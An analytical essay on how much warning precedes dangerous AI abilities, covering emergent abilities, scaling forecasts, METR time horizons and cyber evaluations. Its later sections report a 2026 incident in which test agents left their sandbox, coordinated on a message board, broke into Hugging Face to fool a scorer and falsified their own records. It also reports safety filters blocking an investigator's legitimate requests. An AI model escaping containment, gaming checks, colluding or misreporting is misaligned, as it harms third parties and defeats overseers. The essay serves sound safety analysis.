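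Szilard had seen the danger much earlier. In September 1933, just after the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed talk of atomic power as moonshine, Szilard realised that an element that released two neutrons for each one it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction. He patented the idea and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. But he didn't know which element would work, and after his candidates failed he wrote to the Admiralty in December 1938 to withdraw the patent. Weeks later he heard that uranium could split and cancelled the request. His case shows that an insider can foresee a danger from theory alone, but we can't infer from it how often such fears come true, since few people remember the scientists who worried about weapons that proved impossible.

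Other physicists generally came to accept that nuclear weapons were plausible once there was an experiment to discuss. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* dates this change to about 1939, six years before the first bomb. Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing their results, but a French group led by Frédéric Joliot published anyway. Wartime secrecy later hid the work from the public, and most people learned of the bomb only after the United States dropped one on Hiroshima.

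In AI, the delay between insiders and the public learning of an advance can be much shorter. On 3 November 2018, Oriol Vinyals of DeepMind said it was "still a bit early" for people to play against the company's StarCraft program. Less than six weeks later, the program had beaten a professional five times in a row, according to AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*. Vinyals may have been cautious rather than surprised. DeepMind announced the result in January 2019, so outsiders learned of it about six weeks after the company did.

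A commenter on Sempere's post argued that a smooth curve means little if only a few specialists were watching it, and asked whether progress in ships had been continuous from the Aztecs' point of view. The amount of warning also depends on who has to be convinced. The physicists who could have agreed to stop publishing had evidence in 1939, six years before the first atomic bomb, while voters did not have it until August 1945, when the weapon already existed.

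## Whether AI abilities appear gradually in experiments and benchmarks

Researchers have much better records of progress in language models than of progress in ships or explosives. Developers often train one design at many sizes and give every version the same tests, so researchers can check whether an ability grows steadily with size or appears suddenly.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of abilities that seemed to appear suddenly. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extending the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. In one of its examples, small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero at simple arithmetic, even as training compute (the number of calculations used to train a model) rose by several factors of ten. The version with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable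 numbers inside a model) then did far better than chance.

Experts can also misjudge why smaller models fail. GPT-3 did no better than guessing on Word in Context, which tests whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. Its developers thought the model's design might be the cause and suggested a different one. Google's PaLM later beat chance with much the same design and about eight times the compute.

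These jumps may be more gradual in time than they look on a chart. The two largest versions of PaLM differed about tenfold in compute, with no version in between. At the growth rates Genewein and colleagues give, a tenfold increase takes about 21 months from computing power alone, or 12 months if better algorithms are also counted. An ability missing from one model and present in the next could therefore have taken a year or more to develop, and a model of intermediate size might have shown it in part.

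### How steady improvement can look like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. A language model produces text in short pieces called tokens. Suppose its chance of getting each token right, *p*, rises smoothly as the model grows. If an answer has *L* tokens and counts only when all of them are right, the chance of a correct answer is roughly *p*ᴸ. The same arithmetic applies to any task whose steps must all succeed.

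| Success at each step | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | Below 0.01% |
| 90% | 35% | Below 0.01% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Someone who looks only at the last column sees no change while the model's success rate on each step rises from 80% to 95%, and then sees an ability appear.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether GPT-3's apparent jump in arithmetic ability came from the way its answers were marked. When they counted the wrong digits in the same answers, instead of marking each whole sum right or wrong, scores improved steadily with model size. They also asked many more questions, because a model that gets one sum in a thousand right will usually score zero on a test of a hundred. On the larger test, even the small models beat chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tests,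 over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two ways of marking, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. The researchers also made image-processing networks seem to acquire abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough measure.

This is only partly reassuring, because success in the real world is often all-or-nothing too. A ten-step plan to break into a bank's network may achieve nothing if the ninth step fails, so the danger would rise as sharply as the figures in the middle column of the table. The smooth figures provide a warning only if somebody measures the separate steps and works out what they imply for the whole task.

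The independence of the steps is also an assumption, and it fails when a model can correct its own mistakes. A model that succeeds at 80% of steps completes 11% of ten-step tasks. If it learns to notice every mistake and try once more, its success rate at each step rises to 96%, and it completes 66% of the tasks. Tests that score only the first attempt at each step would show no change.

### Jumps that gentler marking does not remove

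Many of the tests that Wei and colleagues collected are multiple-choice, so small errors can't multiply over a long answer. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice marking doesn't account for how confident a model is. When they used the Brier score, which measures how far a model's stated probabilities are from the truth, the jumps in the performance of Google's LaMDA models disappeared.

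*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects that a Brier score can improve without any learning. On questions with four options, a model that always puts 100% on the first option averages 1.5, where lower is better. A model that always puts 25% on each option scores 0.75, though neither model uses the question. A smooth improvement in the score might therefore reflect only a drop in overconfidence, and the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones could still arrive abruptly.

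There is also direct evidence that some jumps remain when performance is measured on a continuous scale. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) used such a measure, based on probabilities, and found abrupt improvement on two standard tests: MMLU, which covers knowledge in 57 subjects, and CommonsenseQA, which covers common sense.

For warning, finding a measure that moves before a jump matters more than knowing whether the jump is real. Wei and colleagues looked for such a measure and found that small models assigned steadily higher probability to the correct answers while their test scores stayed flat, but they couldn't tell from this at what size the scores would rise.

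### Forecasting an ability before any model has it

Snell and colleagues found a way to estimate how large ordinary models must be before they begin to succeed at a task. They gave small models extra training on the task (fine-tuning), and the ability appeared at a smaller size than it otherwise would. With more training examples, it appeared at an even smaller size. They made their estimate by measuring this shift and extending it back to a model with no extra training.

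The researchers tested the method on models whose larger versions already had the abilities. On the knowledge test, it worked with models that had used 4.3 times less compute than the first model to succeed. The factor was 3.9 for school mathematics, 2.3 for judging grammar and only 1.9 for common sense. If computing power grows 3.75-fold a year, as Genewein and colleagues' figures imply, these factors give 6 to 13 months of warning. Better algorithms would shorten this warning time.

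If fine-tuning can make an ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, someone with access to such a model could fine-tune it to have a dangerous ability before standard tests detected that ability in any model.

A newer method predicts scores much further ahead. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) made tests gradually easier, for example by showing the model the first part of a worked solution. A small model that scores zero without help may succeed when it sees half of the solution, and its score rises smoothly as it sees more. The researchers fitted one curve to the combined effects of model size and help, then used it to predict the score of a larger model without help.

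The most detailed experiment forecast the final model's score on school mathematics using only models with at most a thousandth of its compute. The forecast was within 3 percentage points of the actual score of 25.9%, while a standard forecast from the same small models was 13 points too low. Across several families of models and three tests, the method reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. But the main results leave out cases in which even the largest model scored zero without help, which are the cases most like a dangerous ability that no existing model has.

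Other forecasters have reported small errors too. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on the records of published models. It predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that scores on several popular tests follow directly from the size of the training budget. But Hu and colleagues observed that some abilities level off as models grow and others get worse, so no single formula fits every ability.

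The training budget is also only one influence on a model's abilities. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites research in which models with similar initial training differed widely because of what their developers did afterwards. All of these methods also need a test of the ability in question, so they can't be used to forecast a danger that nobody has thought of.

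### A steady index and sudden scores

Frontier models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen quite steadily. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) give scores of 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The pace increased in 2024 and has since stayed at around 15 points a year.

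Scores on individual tests can rise sharply within months. ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) put the best AI score at 0.5% when the test came out in March. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and Astra scored 62.7% in September under the same conditions. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with software that let it manage its memory in a way OpenAI had designed. The model was the same in both runs, so a large part of the score depended on the tools around it.

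The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, also rose quickly, from about 5% at its launch in July 2025 to 97.6%, achieved by Astra, in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected the problems and reduced their number from 50 to 43 in between, but corrections can't account for a rise of that size.

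The same progress can produce a steady rise in an index of general ability and sudden jumps in scores on individual tests. In the invented example below, general ability rises by 5 points every four months, and each 5-point rise multiplies the odds of success on any test by ten.

| Month | General ability | Score on an easier test | Score on a harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 9% | 0% |
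| 4 | 145 | 50% | 0% |
| 8 | 150 | 91% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 155 | 99% | 1% |
| 16 | 160 | 99.9% | 9% |
| 20 | 165 | 100% | 50% |
| 24 | 170 | 100% | 91% |

Scores on the harder test stay near zero for a year, then rise from 1% to 91% in the next. An index that combines many tests of different difficulty rises smoothly because scores on at least one of them are always climbing.

ARC-AGI-3 roughly fits this pattern. A score of 0.5% is odds of 1 to 199, 30.2% is about 1 to 2.3, and 62.7% is about 1.7 to 1. The odds doubled about every three weeks, both from March to July and from July to September. This calculation uses three scores by two companies' models, and a score on these puzzles isn't simply a chance of success. It suggests that progress on the test was fast throughout, with no sudden change in July. But nobody could have calculated the rate in March, because there was no earlier score to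 compare with the best one at the time, 0.5%.

The index can also stay on trend while an ability that matters for safety improves much faster than expected. Models usually solve hard problems by writing out their reasoning, which people can then read for signs of trouble. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures what Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. The researchers had forecast, from data up to April 2026, that models would pass 7 minutes on this measure by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They now put Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes, though this estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly everything in the test. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes on mathematics alone. Astra's result came about three years earlier than forecast, a jump too small for AI Impacts to have counted.

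Even an index that covers many abilities can be hard to interpret, as the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic shows. Progress on the company's own version of the index sped up by a factor of 1.9, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew the published points and thought they fitted about as well with a single jump at Claude Mythos, the first of a larger family of models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate. METR had argued against a jump alone, but this explanation combines a jump with faster progress. The difference affects lead time because a one-off gain from a larger model may not recur, while a faster rate keeps shortening the time left.

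The choice of scale can make rapid change look gradual. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that the time horizon at 80% success doubles with every 5 points on Epoch's index. If the rule still holds, the 17-point gap between GPT-5 and Astra corresponds to a time horizon about ten times as long.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures a model's time horizon by giving it tasks, mostly in software, that skilled people have also been timed doing. It fits a curve to the model's success rate against the time the tasks took people, and the 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives 50% horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

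Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reproduces METR's later figures, with 95% confidence intervals that show how uncertain each one is.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes (21 to 105) |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 minutes (32 to 132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes (27 to 170) |

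From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon more than doubled, while the 80% horizon grew by less than half. If a model had the same small chance of failing in every minute of work, its 50% horizon would be about 3.1 times its 80% horizon. For Opus 4.6, it was about ten times. The models could complete some very long tasks but still failed many short ones, so their reliability, which matters for leaving them unsupervised, grew more slowly than the 50% horizon. The psychologist Gary Marcus made a similar complaint in May in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calling 50% a low bar and pointing out that the models had plenty of room to improve on the same tasks at 80% or 95%.

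The doubling time has also changed, partly because AI improved faster and partly because METR changed the tasks. When METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mostly because existing models received new scores. The scores of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Models released since 2024 gave a doubling time of 89 days. In the earlier worked example, the change from 165 days to 131 would shorten the lead time by six months, even though no AI system had changed.

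The estimates became unreliable when models began to pass nearly every task. Lee explains that METR needs some tasks a model can do and some it can't in order to find where the model's ability ends. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left little evidence of its limit, so the interval for its estimate runs from 5.3 hours to 60.6 hours. At one doubling every four months, the two ends are 14 months of progress apart. METR's David Rein warned, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." After testing an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR stated in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

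METR replaced them on 20 November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. That would put progress roughly on the trend of the past two years.

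### A week on the test and 16 minutes at work

A working week is also the point at which the earlier worked example assumed the evidence would become clear, but it didn't end the argument. Within days, Naam published figures suggesting that AI does far worse on real research. On tasks from the companies' own employees, models succeeded 80% of the time only when the work would take a person about 9 minutes at Google or 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for vague or impossible requests. Estimates based on Epoch's index and METR's chart were 41 and 33 times as long.

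Several differences between tests and real work could produce a gap like this. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists some that METR acknowledged in its original tasks. A computer can mark every answer, the tasks involve no other people or AI systems, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. Witkin also objects that the human completion times came from a small, unrepresentative group of METR's peers. Naam adds that an expert who knows a project may work up to ten times as fast as the outsiders METR timed, which would account for much of the gap but not all.

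A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If AI's performance in real work improved as fast as its test results, it would stay about 20 months behind them. Naam argues that it is improving much more slowly, based on OpenAI's figures from June to October. If he is right, the tests greatly overstate how close AI is to automating research. But employees choose which tasks to give to AI, and they may hand over harder ones as it gets better, which would hold down the success rate even if the models were improving quickly. Testing each new model on the same real tasks would show how much of the slow growth comes from changes in the tasks employees choose.

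In its new tests, METR also found a large gap between models' performance on work that is easy to check and on work that needs judgement. METR asked models to design new ways of testing AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Research depends heavily on choosing what to try next, so this weakness could slow the automation of AI research even if models can write all the code.

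### Ceilings and floors

AI tests now become outdated quickly. METR introduced its larger set of tasks in January 2026, but by May it could no longer measure the best model reliably. The replacement came six months after that. If the time horizon was doubling every four months, it roughly tripled while nobody could measure it reliably.

Longer tasks will be harder to produce because somebody has to do each one to measure how long it takes. At the reported pace, the horizon would grow from a week's work to four months' work in about 16 months. After that, a person would take longer to complete one task than the models would take to double their horizon. Hiring more people won't make any single task go faster. METR can estimate the times instead, as it did for its longest new tasks, but this makes the results easier to dispute.

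A test that has reached its ceiling can still show that a model has passed a danger threshold. A reading of "at least 16 hours" is enough if the threshold is 10 hours, though it can't show how far past the threshold the model is. It is much less useful for estimating lead time, which depends on how fast the model's successors are improving. Thresholds therefore need to be well within the range a test can measure, and developers need a harder test ready before models reach the top of the current one.

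A graded test with no maximum score can keep measuring improvement as AI systems get better. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes one that compares how much people and AI systems need to spend to achieve the same improvement. In a public contest to train a small language model faster, people spent about $2,500 on each 1% gain, although METR considers this estimate very uncertain. AI was cheaper only for budgets below a limit that ranged from zero to $3,300, depending on the model. GPT-5 made no real progress, while Claude Opus 4.8 found an improvement of about 1.5%.

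The results on judgement have the opposite problem. When METR's staff find none of the models' designs useful, the score is zero, which is as uninformative as GPT-3's early arithmetic scores. The next model might also produce nothing useful, or it might produce a great deal. A method like the hints of van Adrichem and colleagues could help tell these cases apart. Researchers could give models part of a good design and record how much of it each new model needed before METR's staff found the result useful. If that amount fell from model to model, it would be a warning that the score was about to rise above zero.

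## Which came first in cyber attack ability, the evidence or the danger

The public record on AI's ability to carry out cyber attacks is fuller than for any other dangerous AI ability. Government testers have measured it since 2023, OpenAI announces when a model reaches one of its danger thresholds for cyber attacks, and in July 2026 AI agents broke into a real company. Anyone can therefore compare the dates of the warnings with the date of the harm.

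### What tests had shown by May

Much of the early evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In a capture-the-flag test, a model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model could complete the expert-level tests before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time.

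AISI also built a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that it estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all of them, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference between 3 and 6 could easily be chance. The newer version also completed a second simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, which is a better sign of progress because no model had finished that simulation before.

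These simulations were easier than real attacks. The model started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI therefore said it couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

AISI also quickly revised its estimates of the pace of progress. In November 2025 it estimated that the time horizon for cyber tasks, at 80% success, was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which cut the expected time for an eightfold increase from two years to about 14 months. The two newest models then exceeded even that trend.

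Even these figures understated what the models could do. AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to compare models over time. Without the limit, the models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a time horizon. An attacker, or a developer running a large test, can let a model work for much longer than the limit allows.

### Ratings that came before proof

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, sets out its danger thresholds. A model rated High in cybersecurity could meaningfully help someone do real harm. To be rated Critical, a model must be able to either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

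OpenAI had expected its models to reach the first threshold. It rated an earlier coding model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, below High, but wrote in the model's system card, a safety document published with a release, that it expected ability to keep rising rapidly. On 5 February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as High. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but couldn't rule it out. Fortune (2026) quotes a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", without that qualification.

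Under a precautionary rating, safeguards apply until somebody shows that a model is below the threshold. OpenAI took this approach again with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out the Critical level, and it paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. It confirmed the rating on 1 September, so waiting for proof would have delayed those rules by 25 days.

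The evidence was fairly strong. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra scored 100% on a public test of attack skills. The model might have seen some of the answers in training, so the company built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In assessments led by experts, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. These are OpenAI's findings about its own product, though a company has little commercial reason to exaggerate a danger that forces it to restrict sales.

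| Date in 2026 | Event | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High | Precautionary rating |
| April | Mythos Preview completes AISI's 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts | Test result |
| May | A newer version completes it in 6 of 10, and a second simulation in 3 of 10 | Test result |
| June | Unauthorised access to an Australian Medicare portal | Incident |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Incident |
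| 7 August | OpenAI cannot rule out that Astra is Critical | Precautionary rating |
| 1 September | OpenAI declares that Astra is Critical | Formal finding |

The Hugging Face breach began about five months after the first High rating and just over seven weeks before the Critical one. The Medicare incident, which involved Australia's public health insurance scheme, came earlier, but the order of events is the same without it.

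### The breach of Hugging Face

The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July, OpenAI was running a cyber test called ExploitGym, in which each AI agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards it uses for customers so it could measure what the models could do without them. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access.

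Many of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on such tasks began leaving messages for one another on an improvised message board, and some found a way out to the internet. There they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. Between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator access across several groups of servers.

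Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Its monitoring system, which uses AI to sort security alerts, connected several signals over the weekend of the attack, and the company locked the agents out on 13 July. Three days later, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack but that the company didn't know which model was responsible.

OpenAI didn't know either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its own data. Two days later an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were attacking OpenAI's internal systems. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI learned of its role nine days after the breach began and told the public the next day.

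### Which models took part

OpenAI (2026) at first attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". Readers could easily have mistaken the second model for Astra, which was then close to release. A week later, the company clarified that the second model was a research prototype it had never meant to release, and that no model planned for release had taken part.

An outside investigation supports this. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reading records of what the agents did and wrote. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they attribute about 95% of the agents to the research prototype and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, though they could not rule out a small contribution from other models. We can't tell from these shares which model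 was more likely to join in, because OpenAI hasn't said how many agents of each kind it launched.

As far as anyone has found, Astra was therefore not among the attackers. But on 19 July, agents using another unreleased model from the same family misbehaved, gaining administrator access inside OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI says this was a separate test run that didn't contribute to the Hugging Face breach. That model also differed from Astra in the later stages of its training, which shape much of a model's behaviour.

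### Why the agents did it

OpenAI first said that the agents broke in to steal the answers to the test. Five weeks later, METR concluded that the agents had already worked out how to produce the hidden text they needed. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and inferred that an automated scorer would check whether they had obtained the text in the intended way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

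OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. Any of these agents could have passed by submitting the text it already had.

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their written reasoning shows that they knew the attack was unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help the group. Some refused. One wrote that the others' access to Hugging Face was "clearly unethical" and left.

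The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found false entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 records, and all of these entries were small tests of the technique. When agents explained why they wanted to alter the records, they always wrote about deceiving the scorer, not people. But a false record would deceive both, and METR acknowledges that it might have missed more skilful falsifications.

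Another reason to treat this account as provisional is that METR had to use AI agents to read most of the records, which were very long. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They sometimes described malicious actions too charitably, and METR couldn't rule out that they had lied. Better evidence might change the explanation again, but it would hardly make the breach less worrying, because agents that break into a company after misunderstanding a test are as hard to predict as agents that do it to steal the answers.

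### The signs inside OpenAI

OpenAI's staff saw several signs of trouble before the breach.

| Date | What staff found | What happened next | Days before the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | Training continued | 46 |
| 27 June | Agents in a cyber test using a message board and probing the internal network | On-call staff advised that they need not stop the test | 14 |
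| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of an internal service | Staff repaired the service, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July | 6 |

Once OpenAI decided to stop the test, on 19 and 20 July, it took about a day to do so. Even the last of these signs therefore left enough time to respond. But none of them became clear evidence, because the people who saw them didn't recognise what they meant. The leaders who handled the July alert didn't know about the message board or understand its importance, although another team had seen agents using one in May. Staff treated the problem as a security flaw in one service and fixed it, but kept agents that had learned to look for such flaws. Within about a day of the restart, some of these agents had found another way to communicate.

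This is the delay between signs and agreement that worried Yudkowsky, but his explanation doesn't fit it well. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that its staff were afraid of looking foolish. The information was spread across different teams, and the company had no firm rule about who should stop a test and when. Under a rule it has since adopted, staff are expected to pause the activity when its monitors raise the most serious kind of alert, unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is much like the alarm Grace recommends, with a trigger and a response agreed on beforehand.

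### A failure of containment or a feat of hacking

Sceptics can reasonably say that the events of July showed more about OpenAI's carelessness than about AI's power. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) describes significant gaps in the company's monitoring and governance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

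OpenAI's findings support much of this. It already used AI monitors to read the reasoning of many of its models, but it hadn't run them on this test. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, though this may be too favourable because it improved them using what it learned from the incident. It also found that models were over 100 times less likely to attack the systems around them when they ran with the instructions and software it provides to customers.

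Poor containment can't fully explain the attack, because it doesn't give a model skills. The agents found previously unknown flaws in two technology companies' systems and combined them into a working attack. AISI's simulations had no defenders, but Hugging Face had people and software watching for intruders. The agents still got deep into its network before anyone stopped them. The publicly exposed credentials made the attack easier, but real attackers use exposed credentials too.

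METR thinks the agents together achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, even if it ran for a long time. OpenAI's definition of Critical describes what "the model" can do, and the tests behind its ratings mostly examine one agent at a time. A group of agents might meet the definition even if none of them would alone. The July attack arguably met the second condition, since no person directed it and the agents had only the general goal of passing a test, but whether it counts depends on whether Hugging Face was a well-protected target, which the definition doesn't settle.

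Rare behaviour is also more likely to appear when many agents are running. Suppose one agent in 10,000 will start a message board for others to join. A test with 100 agents would have a 1% chance of revealing this, while a run of 30,000 would have a 95% chance. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that week, and one agent's request for help was enough to start the main board.

An ability rating also doesn't measure how likely a model is to misuse that ability. After the breach, OpenAI built a simulation that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving their task. GPT-5.6 Sol, rated High, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra, rated Critical, never did. On these results, the more capable model was safer to leave unsupervised, but Astra may have recognised that it was being tested.

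### What the order of events supports

The test results showed, several months before July, that AI was getting better at cyber attacks. A company that improved its defences in February or April would have been better prepared in July. But the results were too general to show where the harm would come from. The safeguards OpenAI introduced with its High rating, such as limits on who could use advanced features, mainly protected against misuse by customers. In July no customer was involved, and OpenAI had deliberately turned the safeguards off.

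The Critical rating came seven weeks after the breach and applied to a model that wasn't involved. A more serious problem than the delay is that the harm occurred without any model that OpenAI had rated Critical. GPT-5.6 Sol was rated only High. The research prototype, which caused most of the damage, wasn't meant for release, and the ratings OpenAI announced were for models it was releasing or about to release. A government that had decided to act only after a developer declared a model Critical would still have been waiting when the breach happened.

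The breach also happened during a test meant to measure this danger, so the evidence and the harm came from the same experiment. Better tests are the usual proposal for getting evidence earlier, but testing a dangerous ability requires containment strong enough for a model whose ability is still unknown. If developers base the containment on what the previous model could do, it will be least adequate when the new model is a large improvement, which is when the test matters most.

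### How far the case carries

The harm in July was recoverable. Hugging Face replaced the stolen credentials, rebuilt the affected servers and found no tampering with the public models it hosts. The breach therefore came well before it was too late to act, and it was some of the clearest evidence of danger anyone had seen. OpenAI called it a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, agreed but thought it might be the last. The order of events shows that real harm can come before a formal finding of danger, but not that irreversible harm would.

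The breach also didn't involve general superhuman AI. The agents spent days trying to defeat a check that didn't exist, and they often got in one another's way. Their advantage came from persistence, speed and numbers, which fits the earlier argument that AI can become dangerous before it surpasses the best humans in quality. OpenAI released Astra two days after rating it Critical, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called it the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. OpenAI evidently treats even its highest cyber rating as a reason to strengthen safeguards and limit access, not as a sign that the danger is out of control.

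Cyber attacks are also unusually easy to study. A computer can check within seconds whether an attack worked, and developers can run thousands of attempts at once. People may get less warning of other dangerous abilities.

### Precaution in biology

Biology is much harder to test, because the important question is whether AI helps people do dangerous work in a real laboratory. OpenAI announced stronger safeguards in June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, without waiting for an answer. By the time it released GPT-5.3-Codex, it was treating its recent models as High.

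The evidence since then has been less alarming than in cyber. A randomised trial published in 2026 tested whether AI models from mid-2025 helped novices with laboratory work, and found no significant improvement over novices who worked without AI. This is a good reason to doubt that those models could turn beginners into capable virologists. It is weaker evidence about newer models, or about people who already have some training.

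A trial can also miss a real effect when few people succeed. Suppose 5% of novices complete a difficult procedure without AI and 10% complete it with AI. A trial with 100 people in each group would find a statistically significant difference only about a quarter of the time.

Even wise precautions can obstruct legitimate work. In July, Hugging Face tried to use commercial AI models to analyse the attack, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face had to run an open model on its own computers instead. Biologists who study dangerous diseases for good reasons can expect similar refusals, which bring no benefit if the models don't help anyone build a weapon.

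The case for precaution is still stronger in biology than in cyber, where a company can replace stolen passwords after an attack. Nobody can recall a virus that has started to spread. Proof also takes longer to obtain in biology, because a laboratory trial needs volunteers, training and weeks of manual work. By the time the results appear, developers have usually released stronger models than the ones tested.

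## Whether new evidence has brought experts and forecasters closer

Better tests and longer trials will help only if informed people can agree on what the results mean. Yudkowsky predicted in 2017 that every sign short of AGI would stay open to dispute. One way to check this is to ask people who disagree about AI what would change their minds, then see whether they do change their minds when that evidence arrives.

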